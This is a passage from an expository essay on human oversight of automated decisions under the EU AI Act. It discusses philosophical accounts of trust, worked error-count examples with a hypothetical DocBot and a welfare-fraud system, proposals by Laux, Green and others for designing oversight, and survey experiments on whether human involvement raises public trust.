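Philosophers disagree about the last part, the motive of the trusted party. On affective accounts, the motive must be goodwill towards the person who trusts. On normative accounts, it must be a commitment to do what one ought to do. Rational accounts require no particular motive and treat trust as a prediction of what someone will do. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy the first three conditions but has neither goodwill nor moral responsibility. AI therefore fits only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust.

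Ryan thinks the word matters because people who say they trust an AI system may credit it with human qualities and forget that its developers and users are responsible for it. With DocBot, a patient might feel let down by the software even though the hospital had bought it without proper tests.

*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues that medical AI needs enforceable rules that give companies a selfish reason to behave well, such as the fear of penalties. People who trust make themselves dependent on somebody's goodwill, and patients are already vulnerable. Asking them to trust AI means asking them to accept that technology companies are free to keep or betray that trust. Under enforceable rules, patients could rely on medical AI without having to believe in anyone's good intentions, and trust might develop later if the companies deserved it.

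Kerasidou and colleagues support this with the failure of care.data, an English plan to reuse patients' medical records for research and other purposes. The public worried about privacy and commercial interests, and the project was eventually withdrawn. Policymakers often cite it as a warning about losing public trust. Kerasidou and colleagues think this account is incomplete because it leaves out officials' failure to take people's reasons for distrust seriously.

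Several replies keep the word "trust" but apply it to people or institutions instead of the AI itself. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Freiman gives the example of a woman who says she trusts a bridge not to collapse, meaning that she trusts the people who built and maintain it. For Knowles and Richards, the public trusts or distrusts "AI-as-an-institution", the whole system that sets and enforces rules for AI, not the individual companies. If companies could use dangerous AI without consequences, this institution would have failed, and the public would be right to distrust it.

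Another reply is that machines can be trustworthy. *Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from what its designers built it to do and from the functions it has acquired through a history of success. DocBot would be trustworthy if it were strongly disposed to do what it is for, even without goodwill. Critics could reply that this stretches the word "obligation" as much as the EU stretched "trustworthy".

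People seem to treat AI as something they can trust, whatever the right definition of trust is. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This can't refute Metzinger, since many people may share the same confusion, but it does mean regulators can't remove the attitude by changing the vocabulary.

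The conceptual point is a weak objection to the AI Act on its own, because providers and deployers would have the same duties if legislators replaced "trustworthy" with "reliable" throughout. Metzinger's example of the untrustworthy company is more useful, because it shows that one should evaluate the hospital as well as DocBot.

The distinction also implies that the overseer is the only safeguard in the Act that a patient can trust on even the strictest philosophical account of trust. The doctor at BetterTogether can care about the patient, make commitments and break them, which may be part of why people find her presence reassuring. The problem with making her role nominal is that the patient then trusts someone whose good intentions cannot affect the treatment.

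### How unwarranted trust affects the number of errors

As in the cancer screening example, a doctor whose oversight is only nominal can still help patients by persuading them to use software that is better than a doctor working alone. In an illustrative group of 1,000 patients, 400 accept DocBot's plans and 600 insist on a doctor working alone. When a doctor signs off on DocBot's plans without ever changing them, 600 accept the plans and 400 insist on a doctor working alone. Doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. In each sum below, DocBot's errors come first and the doctors' errors second.

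| DocBot's accuracy | Errors without the signature | Errors with the signature |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 + 120 = 160 | 60 + 80 = 140 |
| 70% | 120 + 120 = 240 | 180 + 80 = 260 |

With the signature, 200 patients switch from doctors to DocBot. This changes the number of errors by 200 × (the doctors' accuracy − DocBot's accuracy), which is −20 in the first row and +20 in the second. If DocBot were right 80% of the time, the signature would not change the number of errors.

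So unwarranted trust does not always make outcomes worse. In the first row, the 200 patients are wrong about why DocBot's plans are safe, but they are better off for having accepted the plans. However, the signature persuades the patients just as well in the second row.

An average can also hide the harm that the signature does to some patients. Laux and colleagues note that groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust signs of trustworthiness that others accept. Suppose DocBot's 90% accuracy is an average of 95% for 800 patients and 70% for the other 200, who belong to a group that was rare in its training data. If these 200 are the ones who accept DocBot only because of the signature, the errors among them rise from 40 to 60, an increase that their distrust would have prevented.

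Both versions of the example assume the fourth step of the Commission's argument, that people who trust AI more will use it more. Everett and colleagues find that this is far from always true. Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the stakes are high, while others use advice they say they distrust. In one study across several cultures, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgments about equally in response to both. A hospital could therefore raise patients' trust without persuading any of them to accept DocBot, or persuade them to accept it even though they don't trust it.

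Trust based on a false impression may not last, either. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time, patients discover that the doctor never changes anything, and only 200 of the next 1,000 accept DocBot. There will be 20 errors among those 200 patients and 160 among the rest, for a total of 180, which is 20 more than if the hospital had never introduced the signature. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason for honesty, but that reason depends on patients finding out.

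### Deception, consent and the chance to object

If DocBot is right 90% of the time and nobody finds out about the empty signature, the hospital prevents 20 errors per 1,000 patients. Anyone who still objects needs a reason other than the number of errors, most plausibly deception, lack of consent or the loss of a way to appeal.

The hospital deceives patients if it tells them that a doctor checks every plan when it knows she doesn't. It can also mislead them by truthfully saying that a doctor signs every plan, if it expects them to conclude that she checks it. Most people think a doctor shouldn't lie to a patient even for the patient's own good, and it is hard to see why a hospital should have more freedom to deceive. A strict consequentialist would disagree, and might regard the signature as a white lie that spares 20 people the wrong treatment.

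The charge of deception, however, applies to fewer cases than critics might want. A hospital that sincerely but wrongly believes its doctors catch errors is not being dishonest. Legislators who require effective oversight have not deceived anyone either, even if some hospitals only have a doctor sign off. They would come closer to deception if they learned that most oversight was nominal and kept the rule because it reassured the public.

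The objection from consent applies whatever the hospital intended. In the example, 200 patients accept DocBot because of the signature, so whether the doctor reviews the plans is decisive for them. If they are wrong about this, they have not properly agreed to their treatment, even if it is better than the alternative. A patient needs no technical knowledge to understand whether a doctor will check the plan. This answers the possible reply that patients never understand medical software well enough to give informed consent anyway.

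Laux and colleagues point out that consent is meaningless if a public body offers no alternative to its AI system. Our loan applicant's consent is also meaningless if every bank uses scoring software. A nominal officer then doesn't persuade her to accept anything, because she would have been scored regardless.

An applicant refused by a bank may not ask for another review if she believes an officer has considered her case carefully, even if the officer's role was only nominal. A wrong refusal will then stand. Knowles and Richards observe that distrust draws attention to the ways AI falls short of society's values. Reassured applicants are less likely to complain, so the bank and the regulator learn less about what the software gets wrong.

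The loss of appeals can also change the hospital's error totals. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time, and patients who know that software alone wrote their plan get half of its errors corrected by asking for a second opinion. Without the signature, 20 of DocBot's 40 errors remain, and the doctors' 120 errors bring the total to 140. If the signature stops everyone from asking, the total with it is also 140, so it no longer has any advantage. The harm depends on how many patients would have asked for a second opinion and whether anyone could have changed the plan. A hospital can limit this harm by offering every patient a second opinion.

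The best ground for the objection depends on the setting. Consent is the strongest in a hospital where patients can refuse DocBot, and the loss of appeal is the strongest for people who cannot avoid being scored. Both grounds count against winning trust through a false impression. If the overseer really does what people believe she does, neither is a reason to object to seeking trust that the system deserves.

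Respecting patients' consent may lead to more errors. If the hospital admits that the signature changes nothing, the 200 patients may go back to doctors working alone, and errors would rise from 140 back to 160. The hospital can try to persuade them to return by publishing DocBot's results or by giving the doctor enough time and authority to make a difference. If neither works, anyone who insists on telling patients the truth has to accept the 20 additional errors.

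## The proposal to design oversight around the failings of overseers

Some researchers accept that overseers often fail but would still require human oversight. They expect any overseer to make mistakes, lose concentration or give in to pressure, and look for ways to detect these failures and limit the damage.

### Distrust as a principle of design

This approach borrows from political sociology. Sztompka argues in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* that democracies produce trust by building distrust into their institutions. Fixed terms of office, independent courts and the separation of powers are all based on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. These protections make it less risky for citizens to trust an official. The criminologist John Braithwaite makes a similar argument and gives the jury as an example, because twelve jurors are harder to corrupt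 than one.

Laux applies this idea to AI oversight. The aim is to make the oversight more trustworthy, so that any trust people place in it is warranted.

Laux distinguishes two kinds of overseer by whether they can influence the initial decision. First-degree overseers can, such as a doctor who reads an AI diagnosis before choosing a treatment or a bank officer who sees a credit score before deciding on a loan. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeals officers, can only correct a decision after it has been made. A fully automated system has no first-degree overseers once it is running, but its developers have already influenced every decision, for instance by choosing how likely fraud must be before the system blocks a card payment. Laux would therefore give developers some oversight duties where the deployer could not oversee the system effectively alone, as may happen if the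 system keeps learning while in use.

Both kinds of overseer can fail because they have the wrong incentives or lack competence, which includes resistance to bias as well as skill. Laux cites experiments in which laypeople followed advice more readily if they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's advice and their own judgment. A second-degree overseer often has to choose between the software and somebody else's judgment, so Laux suspects that untrained second-degree overseers are more prone to automation bias. This extrapolates from laboratory experiments whose participants were not auditors.

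People in the two roles also have different incentives. A caseworker may approve outputs quickly because she is bored or short of time, while an outside auditor may want repeat business from the company.

### The six principles in a welfare agency

Laux condenses Sztompka's list of democratic safeguards into six principles for AI oversight, intended mainly for public bodies. Suppose a welfare agency uses software that flags 10,000 claims a year as possible fraud. A caseworker reviews each flag and decides whether to stop the payments. Outside auditors later check a sample of the decisions, and claimants can appeal.

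The principle of justification requires the agency to give reasons for using the software and to show that its overseers can do the job. It could test the caseworkers on old files that it knows to be honest or fraudulent. The test might show that they confirm 30% of the flags on honest claimants and 80% of those on fraudulent ones. Laux warns that such figures can create an illusion of certainty about value questions, such as whether it is fair for the software to flag self-employed people more often than others.

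Under the principle of collective decisions, several people decide together, so that one careless or corrupt reviewer does less harm. If 6,000 of the flagged claimants are honest and 4,000 are not, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results would be:

| Who must confirm the fraud | Honest claimants accused | Fraudulent claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,800 | 3,200 |
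| Both of two reviewers | 540 | 2,560 |
| At least two of three reviewers | 1,296 | 3,584 |

Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgments. If Article 14's two-person check on biometric matches were meant to make oversight more competent, it should therefore require a third person. In the example, three reviewers are better than one at both protecting honest claimants and catching fraud. Two reviewers protect honest claimants best but miss more fraud. That trade-off suits biometric identification, because the reason given for the rule in Recital 73 is the harm that an incorrect match can do.

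The figures would be much worse if the reviewers shared the same bias, because three people who all defer to the software do no better than one. Discussion can also amplify reviewers' errors, so the agency should probably have them record their answers separately.

Periodical mandates limit how long someone may hold an oversight role. The agency would replace its auditors every few years so that they have less reason to please it. But new auditors know the system less well, and Laux accepts that rotation can reduce competence. A compromise is to rotate only among auditors who meet a minimum standard.

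The principle of limited competence of institutions uses "competence" to mean legal power, not skill. Under this principle, the department that runs the software should not also choose auditors and decide appeals. Laux worries that the body with the most technical knowledge will gradually gain power because others defer to it. The remedy would be several oversight bodies with comparable expertise that can check each other.

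Justiciability and accountability mean that a claimant can appeal, go to court, and perhaps hold a negligent overseer liable. To show what went wrong, she needs reasons for the decision and information about how the agency reviewed it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave individuals no right to complain. The final Act lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, but a complaint does not by itself restore a claimant's payments.

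Finally, transparency requires the agency to disclose whether people really review the flags, how they do it, and how well they performed when tested. If the reviewers use AI to check the AI, the agency should disclose that too. The information must be clear enough for claimants to understand. Laux wants technical standards under the AI Act to require public disclosure of how overseers perform.

Laux expects every applicable principle to improve incentives but is less sure that they will all improve competence. This seems right, because an auditor can discover that a caseworker spends ten seconds on each file, and the threat of discovery may make her slow down, but it won't help her recognise fraud.

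### Approval before adoption

Laux's principles mostly govern a system already in use. Green, who doubts that existing oversight policies work at all, would make it harder for a government agency to start using an algorithm. The agency would first have to write a report justifying the algorithm and giving evidence for any human oversight it plans. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public or a democratically accountable body approved the report.

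The report starts with "red lines", which are uses that no amount of accuracy or oversight can make acceptable. Green gives police facial recognition as an example. If the proposed use crosses no red line, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and is open to inspection, whether or not people trust it. The more harm an error would do, the higher the standard the algorithm must meet.

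| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

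In the welfare agency, checking whether a claimant's stated income matches her tax record takes little discretion, while deciding whether she meant to deceive anyone takes much more. Under Green's scheme, reliable software could compare the records, but a person would decide whether she had committed fraud. The agency could show that person a fraud score only if research found that scores improve such decisions.

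Green wants developers to start this research by observing laypeople using the algorithm in cheap online experiments, which can reveal common mistakes and suggest remedies. They would then test the best remedies on practitioners in a laboratory. If the results justified adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the oversight in practice, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. This monitoring is essential because a laboratory does not reproduce a caseworker's quotas or her fear of annoying her manager.

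For the democratic stage, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want to use surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. State and federal agencies could instead adapt the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and explains how the final rule takes account of them. Courts often examine whether the agency has done so.

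The two proposals overlap because Laux adopts Green's demand for evidence as part of the principle of justification. They differ mainly in who can stop a project. Under Green's scheme, an agency cannot use an algorithm until it has both evidence and approval. Laux requires no vote and relies more on auditors, courts and appeals while the system runs.

A welfare agency would probably need both a court and a council to oversee its fraud system. Most voters don't claim benefits, so they or their representatives might approve a harsh system without much concern for the honest people it accuses, who therefore need a court. But a court usually hears a case after the payments have stopped, whereas a council can reject a bad system before anyone loses money.

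### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Institutional checks still depend on individuals who can do the work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects. A caseworker has only a "pseudo-option" if the payments stop whatever she enters.
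- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that her mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who overrides a university admissions system to exclude people of colour fails this condition, even with ample power and knowledge.

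According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The first three conditions also serve as a test of whether an operator deserves blame, much like the test Crootof and colleagues propose.

Laux's two problems correspond roughly to three of these conditions. Lack of competence is a failure of knowledge or self-control, and wrong incentives lead to unfitting intentions. Laux doesn't list a lack of causal power as a problem because a first-degree overseer has causal power by definition. In practice it still needs checking, because managers can prohibit overrides, as some did in Polish job centres.

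Sterz and colleagues also compare their conditions with Article 14 and find that it covers causal power and epistemic access but has almost no equivalent of fitting intentions. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, but it doesn't mention the input. A caseworker might understand exactly what a fraud score means and still not know that the software had counted a loan from a claimant's sister as income.

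The paper lists 16 factors that can help or hinder an overseer, from training and stop buttons to exhaustion and time pressure. Some create dilemmas. If a caseworker has to write a report whenever she overrides the software, she may think more carefully, or she may stop overriding it so that she doesn't have to write the report. Green includes written justifications among the existing practices that researchers should test. An agency could reduce the deterrent by also asking for reasons when she agrees with the software, though that would take more time.

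An overseer's roles can also conflict. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness may neglect the second task when the two seem to clash. A caseworker with a target for recovered money would face a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research about work design, calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked dimension of oversight, although Sterz and colleagues had included it among their 16 factors.

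One difficulty with the four conditions is that they describe the overseer rather than her results. A well-informed, attentive and conscientious caseworker might still be bad at recognising fraud. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacks the "sufficient" knowledge their definition requires, but then one can tell whether she meets the conditions only by measuring how much harm she prevents. They say they left such terms vague deliberately, because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge and powers from overseeing an admissions system. The conditions are probably most useful for finding out why oversight fails, after someone has measured its results and shown that it does.

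### Three demands and three layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Laux and two of the researchers behind the four conditions are co-authors, so the framework develops their earlier work more than it independently confirms it.

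Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when caseworkers process claims by hand during a breakdown. In error detection, the person notices that a system which seems to be working has produced a bad output. In synergy, the person corrects enough bad outputs, and leaves enough good ones unchanged, that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

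An overseer who is good at detecting errors can still do harm. The single reviewers in the table above prevent 4,200 of the 6,000 wrongful accusations that would follow if the agency acted on every flag, but they also let through 800 fraudulent claims. Article 14 gives overseers the means to carry out a handover and correct errors, but it does not expressly require synergy.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. They illustrate these with software that transcribes job applicants' recorded video interviews and scores their answers. If the sound is poor or English is not the applicant's first language, the transcript may contain more errors and the score may be too low.

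- In the real-time layer, a hiring manager sees a warning about transcription errors and can ignore the score for that applicant.
- In the systemic layer, a technician compares scores across groups over time and can stop the rating software.
- In the compliance layer, an officer decides whether a reported pattern is unfair. She can also stop the software and propose a remedy.

The systemic layer helps reveal patterns that are hard to notice one file at a time. If non-native speakers score eight points too low on average, a technician with a year of scores can see the gap. Systemic oversight mainly prevents future errors, though, so an applicant whom the company wrongly rejected last month also needs an appeal.

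In every layer, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and observe the effect. They can also pass a problem on to another layer. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible at the time.

Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that having two designated overseers could diffuse responsibility. Adding more layers of oversight can make this worse. Caseworkers at the welfare agency might confirm flags more quickly because they know auditors will review them later, while the auditors assume the caseworkers have been careful. The agency therefore has to specify which errors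 each group must catch.

### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that extra reviewers take more time. If a review takes half an hour, the welfare agency needs 5,000 hours a year for one reviewer per flag and 15,000 for three. Calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which would happen in 3,800 cases, would reduce the total to 11,900 hours with the same results as three reviewers for every flag. Compared with a single reviewer, the additional 6,900 hours prevent 504 wrongful accusations and catch 384 more fraudulent claims, or roughly one error avoided for every eight hours of work. That seems worthwhile if a wrongful accusation can make a family lose its home, but less so if it only causes a short delay. If the reviewers share the same bias, the extra hours may bring no improvement.

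Proponents can reply that Article 14 requires only measures proportionate to the risk, so an agency can concentrate its checks on the decisions that could do the most harm. Apart from the expense, checking everything may also undermine trust. According to Sztompka, institutional distrust creates trust only if it stays mostly in the background, like insurance that people rarely use. Braithwaite acknowledges that distrust can harm relations in a workplace. A caseworker whose managers constantly test her may become more careful, or may lose the motivation that made her good at the job.

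Another objection is that every overseer needs an overseer. If the agency can't trust its caseworkers, it is unclear why it should trust the auditors, or the people who audit them. The sociologist Susan Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, found a similar pattern in other institutions long before the AI Act. The people and rules that guard against betrayals of trust create new opportunities for abuse, and societies sometimes respond to failures by trusting more guardians.

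The regress need not be endless, because each layer has fewer errors left to catch. With three reviewers, the agency still accuses 1,296 honest claimants. If a further check caught half of these errors, 648 would remain, and another equally good check would leave 324. Eventually, another check would cost more than the harm it prevents. Extra checks help only if they can catch what the earlier ones missed. If every reviewer relies on the same faulty income data, adding more layers may not reduce the errors.

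Laux would have oversight bodies check each other instead of adding ever higher ones, and suggests that competition between providers of oversight might help. The example is aviation, where Airbus let automation override the pilot to prevent human error, while its rival Boeing let the pilot override the automation. The comparison is doubtful because airlines suffer when aircraft crash, so they have a strong reason to buy safe ones, but a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Competition would be safer if a regulator assigned the auditors. Appeals and courts are a better answer to the regress, because the claimant has her own reason to expose an error and knows without an auditor that her payments have stopped.

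The designs also fit private companies less well. Green's proposal covers only government, and a bank has no city council to approve its scoring software. Laux argues that private institutions also owe a justification to the people they make decisions about, and cites Meta's Oversight Board as evidence that a company can set up an appeals process. Panels of five members from varied backgrounds review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. In 2022 the board decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. But Meta set up the board by choice, and few companies would volunteer for such a check. A financial regulator could demand evidence about banks' overseers and publish the results. This would achieve much of what Laux wants, but it would not include Green's public vote.

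The most serious weakness of these proposals is the lack of evidence, since none comes with a field trial of the full design. Laux's table lists predicted effects, Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis, and Gaube and colleagues tested their template by filling it in themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* relies on workshops. Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm, but he does not show that his own procedure leads agencies to better decisions.

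Proponents mostly admit this. Sterz and colleagues call for empirical studies and argue that it is premature to dismiss oversight until someone has clarified what makes it effective. Gaube and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point and leave open what regulators should do where effective oversight is impossible. They also warn that people may lose the skills they need for oversight as they rely more on AI, and that systems of several interacting AI agents may leave no room for people to intervene in real time. Such systems might need built-in limits before deployment.

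Some elements, such as juries, appeals and audits, have long histories elsewhere, which makes them more plausible but does not show that they work for AI. The welfare agency could test the new reviews by introducing them first in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing how many honest claimants each half accuses.

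## Whether human involvement raises public trust in AI

The European Commission's trust argument supports oversight only if people trust an AI system more when they know a human is involved. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people to imagine a decision and rate it. Their results conflict, partly because the studies compare different things. An oversight rule adds a person to software, so the most relevant comparison is between software alone and the same software with an overseer. Many experiments instead compare software with a person working alone. These show whether people mind AI, but not whether an overseer would reassure them.

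### Software with and without a human

*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021) reports an early test, Naomi Aoki's online experiment on nursing-care plans. Participants trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more if Aoki assured them that humans would keep making the decisions.

In a larger, pre-registered experiment in Hungary, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, presented 2,100 people with hypothetical decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. One randomly chosen group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other read about decisions supported by AI. Here too, the first group found the decisions more trustworthy, except in financial investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had open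 personalities.

This contrast seems closer to comparing people with software than to comparing software with and without an overseer. The exception for investments is also a reason not to assume that loan applicants would react like patients, though applicants differ from investors too, because an investor chooses to take a risk, whereas a bank judges the applicant.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, made the more relevant comparison and found no benefit from adding a human. They ran two pre-registered experiments, one with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and one with 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about something like acid reflux or giving up smoking and received an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but a third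 of them believed that a physician had written them, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a physician and AI had worked together. (In fact ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, so the third label was the true one.)

In the first experiment, participants rated the physician's answers as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small difference, meaning that a random person in the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person in the chatbot group about 58% of the time. The physician's answers were also rated 0.29 standard deviations higher than those from the physician and AI combined, so adding a physician to the AI made no measurable difference. In the second experiment, the combined answers came from a chatbot and a licensed doctor who had revised and supplemented its answers, which sounds a lot like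 meaningful oversight, but the pattern was the same.

A small benefit is still possible, because the first experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations but would usually have missed one of 0.1.

An American experiment found a large effect. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash and visiting a clinic where a booth photographs it and an AI model suggests a diagnosis. Each person chose six times between two versions of the visit, which differed at random in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, who had approved it and what data its developers had used. These features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit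 if a clinician was present, and ratings of trust followed much the same pattern.

Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. First, Bracic's respondents saw two visits side by side, so they could hardly overlook the clinician, while each of Reis's participants saw only one arrangement. An earlier experiment by Nagtegaal suggests that this matters. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that Nagtegaal's participants preferred a human with software to a human alone for complex tasks only if they could compare the two. A patient choosing between hospitals can make a similar comparison, but our loan applicant sees only her own bank's procedure. Second, a clinician in the room can look at the rash and answer questions, while a patient never meets the doctor who edits a chatbot's answer.

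A professional's use of AI can also reduce trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde described physicians to 1,276 adults. The average rating for trustworthiness was 3.88 if the description did not mention AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 if it did, even if the physician used AI only for administration. A hospital might therefore lose trust by giving its doctors AI, even if it might gain some by adding a doctor to an AI system. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about summaries of clinical trials, found a consistent pattern, with patients trusting humans working alone the most and AI without human involvement the least.

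People don't always prefer more human involvement. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reviews a study in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer university admissions decisions than a committee. In another, 600 participants saw no difference in fairness between a judge who set bail alone and one who used a computer program. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people who read about the benefits of AI in routine government tasks trusted the government more than people who read about purely human management, but also felt less in control. When the researchers instead drew attention to the tensions in delegating tasks to AI, trust fell below the level for human management.

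The content of advice can also matter more than whether a human or an AI gives it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found that participants considered a nurse more credible than AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive made a bigger difference.

### Surveys of what people prefer

Surveys find wide support for human involvement. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of representative samples of the Swiss population, one of 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and one of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Across seven decisions, including loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners, the average share of respondents who found a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%.

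The researchers also asked how people or AI should ideally make each decision:

| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

About two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI. But support for AI decisions with human oversight fell, and the share who wanted no AI at all rose by more than seven points. Some people who would have accepted a supervised system in 2022 may have wanted no system in 2023. The two samples were made up of different people, and much else happened in those 17 months, so one can't be sure that ChatGPT caused the change.

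These answers measure what people would accept or prefer, not how much an overseer changes their trust. An applicant might trust scoring software to predict defaults accurately but still want a human to decide so that she can explain a missed payment. Another might distrust the software but accept it because the decision is trivial. The question about acceptability didn't mention an overseer, so the rise from 23.9% to 30.1% can't show whether one would have helped.

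Much of the research on public attitudes to AI relies on ordinary surveys, which are much less effective than survey experiments at showing what causes trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, while only 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments.

Newer polls cover more countries but measure attitudes to AI in general. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys from 47 countries in 2024 and 2025 and found that attitudes to AI tend to be less favourable in more democratic countries. The Swiss and Hungarian results may therefore not hold everywhere.

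### Whether the human's role makes a difference

Together, the studies suggest that people respond better to a human who decides with help from AI than to one who checks AI's decisions. The assurance that worked in Aoki's study was that humans would make the decisions. In the Swiss survey, more people wanted a human to decide with AI advice than wanted AI to decide under human oversight. Yurrita and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which a human supervised either every automated decision or only those in which the software had low confidence. Supervision did not make the process seem significantly fairer than full automation in either experiment.

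Yurrita and colleagues then tested how people judged a human who used the software's output as one source of information. Their 223 participants read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered the human with software more able and benevolent than software alone, and those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to think the process fair.

This is only a pattern across studies that differ in country, subject and method, and several of them measured fairness instead of trust. If it holds, a bank that lets software refuse small loans while an officer watches could comply with Article 14 and still gain little trust.

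Hermstrüwer and Langenbach come closest to testing the overseer's role directly. Their participants read about predictive policing, school admissions or the placement of refugees, and judged the fairness of one of four procedures:

- an official decides alone;
- an official decides and uses an algorithm's prediction as additional information;
- an official decides but more often than not just relies on the prediction;
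- the algorithm decides alone.

Participants rated the second procedure the fairest and the fourth the least fair, so they did care about what the official did. But according to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, people did not seem to mind much whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it. An official who usually deferred to the algorithm still scored better than the algorithm alone. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the differences, which suggests that some participants took human involvement as a sign that the decisions would be right.

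Patients also seem to care whether a doctor thinks independently. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, ran two pre-registered experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 participants. These people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment varied the timing as well, so that the doctor looked at the AI's output either together with the images or only after forming an opinion. The doctor always made the final decision. Participants rated their trust in it, and their willingness to follow the advice, from 1 to 7:

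| What the doctor did | Trust | Willingness to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Saw highlighted images from the start | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Judged first, then saw highlighted images | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Saw the AI's diagnosis from the start | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Judged first, then saw the AI's diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, trust was about half a point higher if the doctor had judged first. Participants' comments give a sensible reason. They worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and one wanted a doctor who "questions the results and does not blindly trust the AI". So at least some people distinguish between a doctor who adds a second opinion and one who may only repeat the first. (On whether doctors and other overseers really rely on AI too much, see "Whether human overseers correct errors and discrimination".)

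The same doctor had the same authority in every version, so the experiment isolates the effect of apparent independence. It doesn't show that participants would recognise an effective doctor. Someone can form an independent opinion and be wrong, and the descriptions didn't say whether the doctor and the AI agreed. The participants were also unusual patients. Their average age was about 25, around 70% were women, and most were part-time students with jobs.

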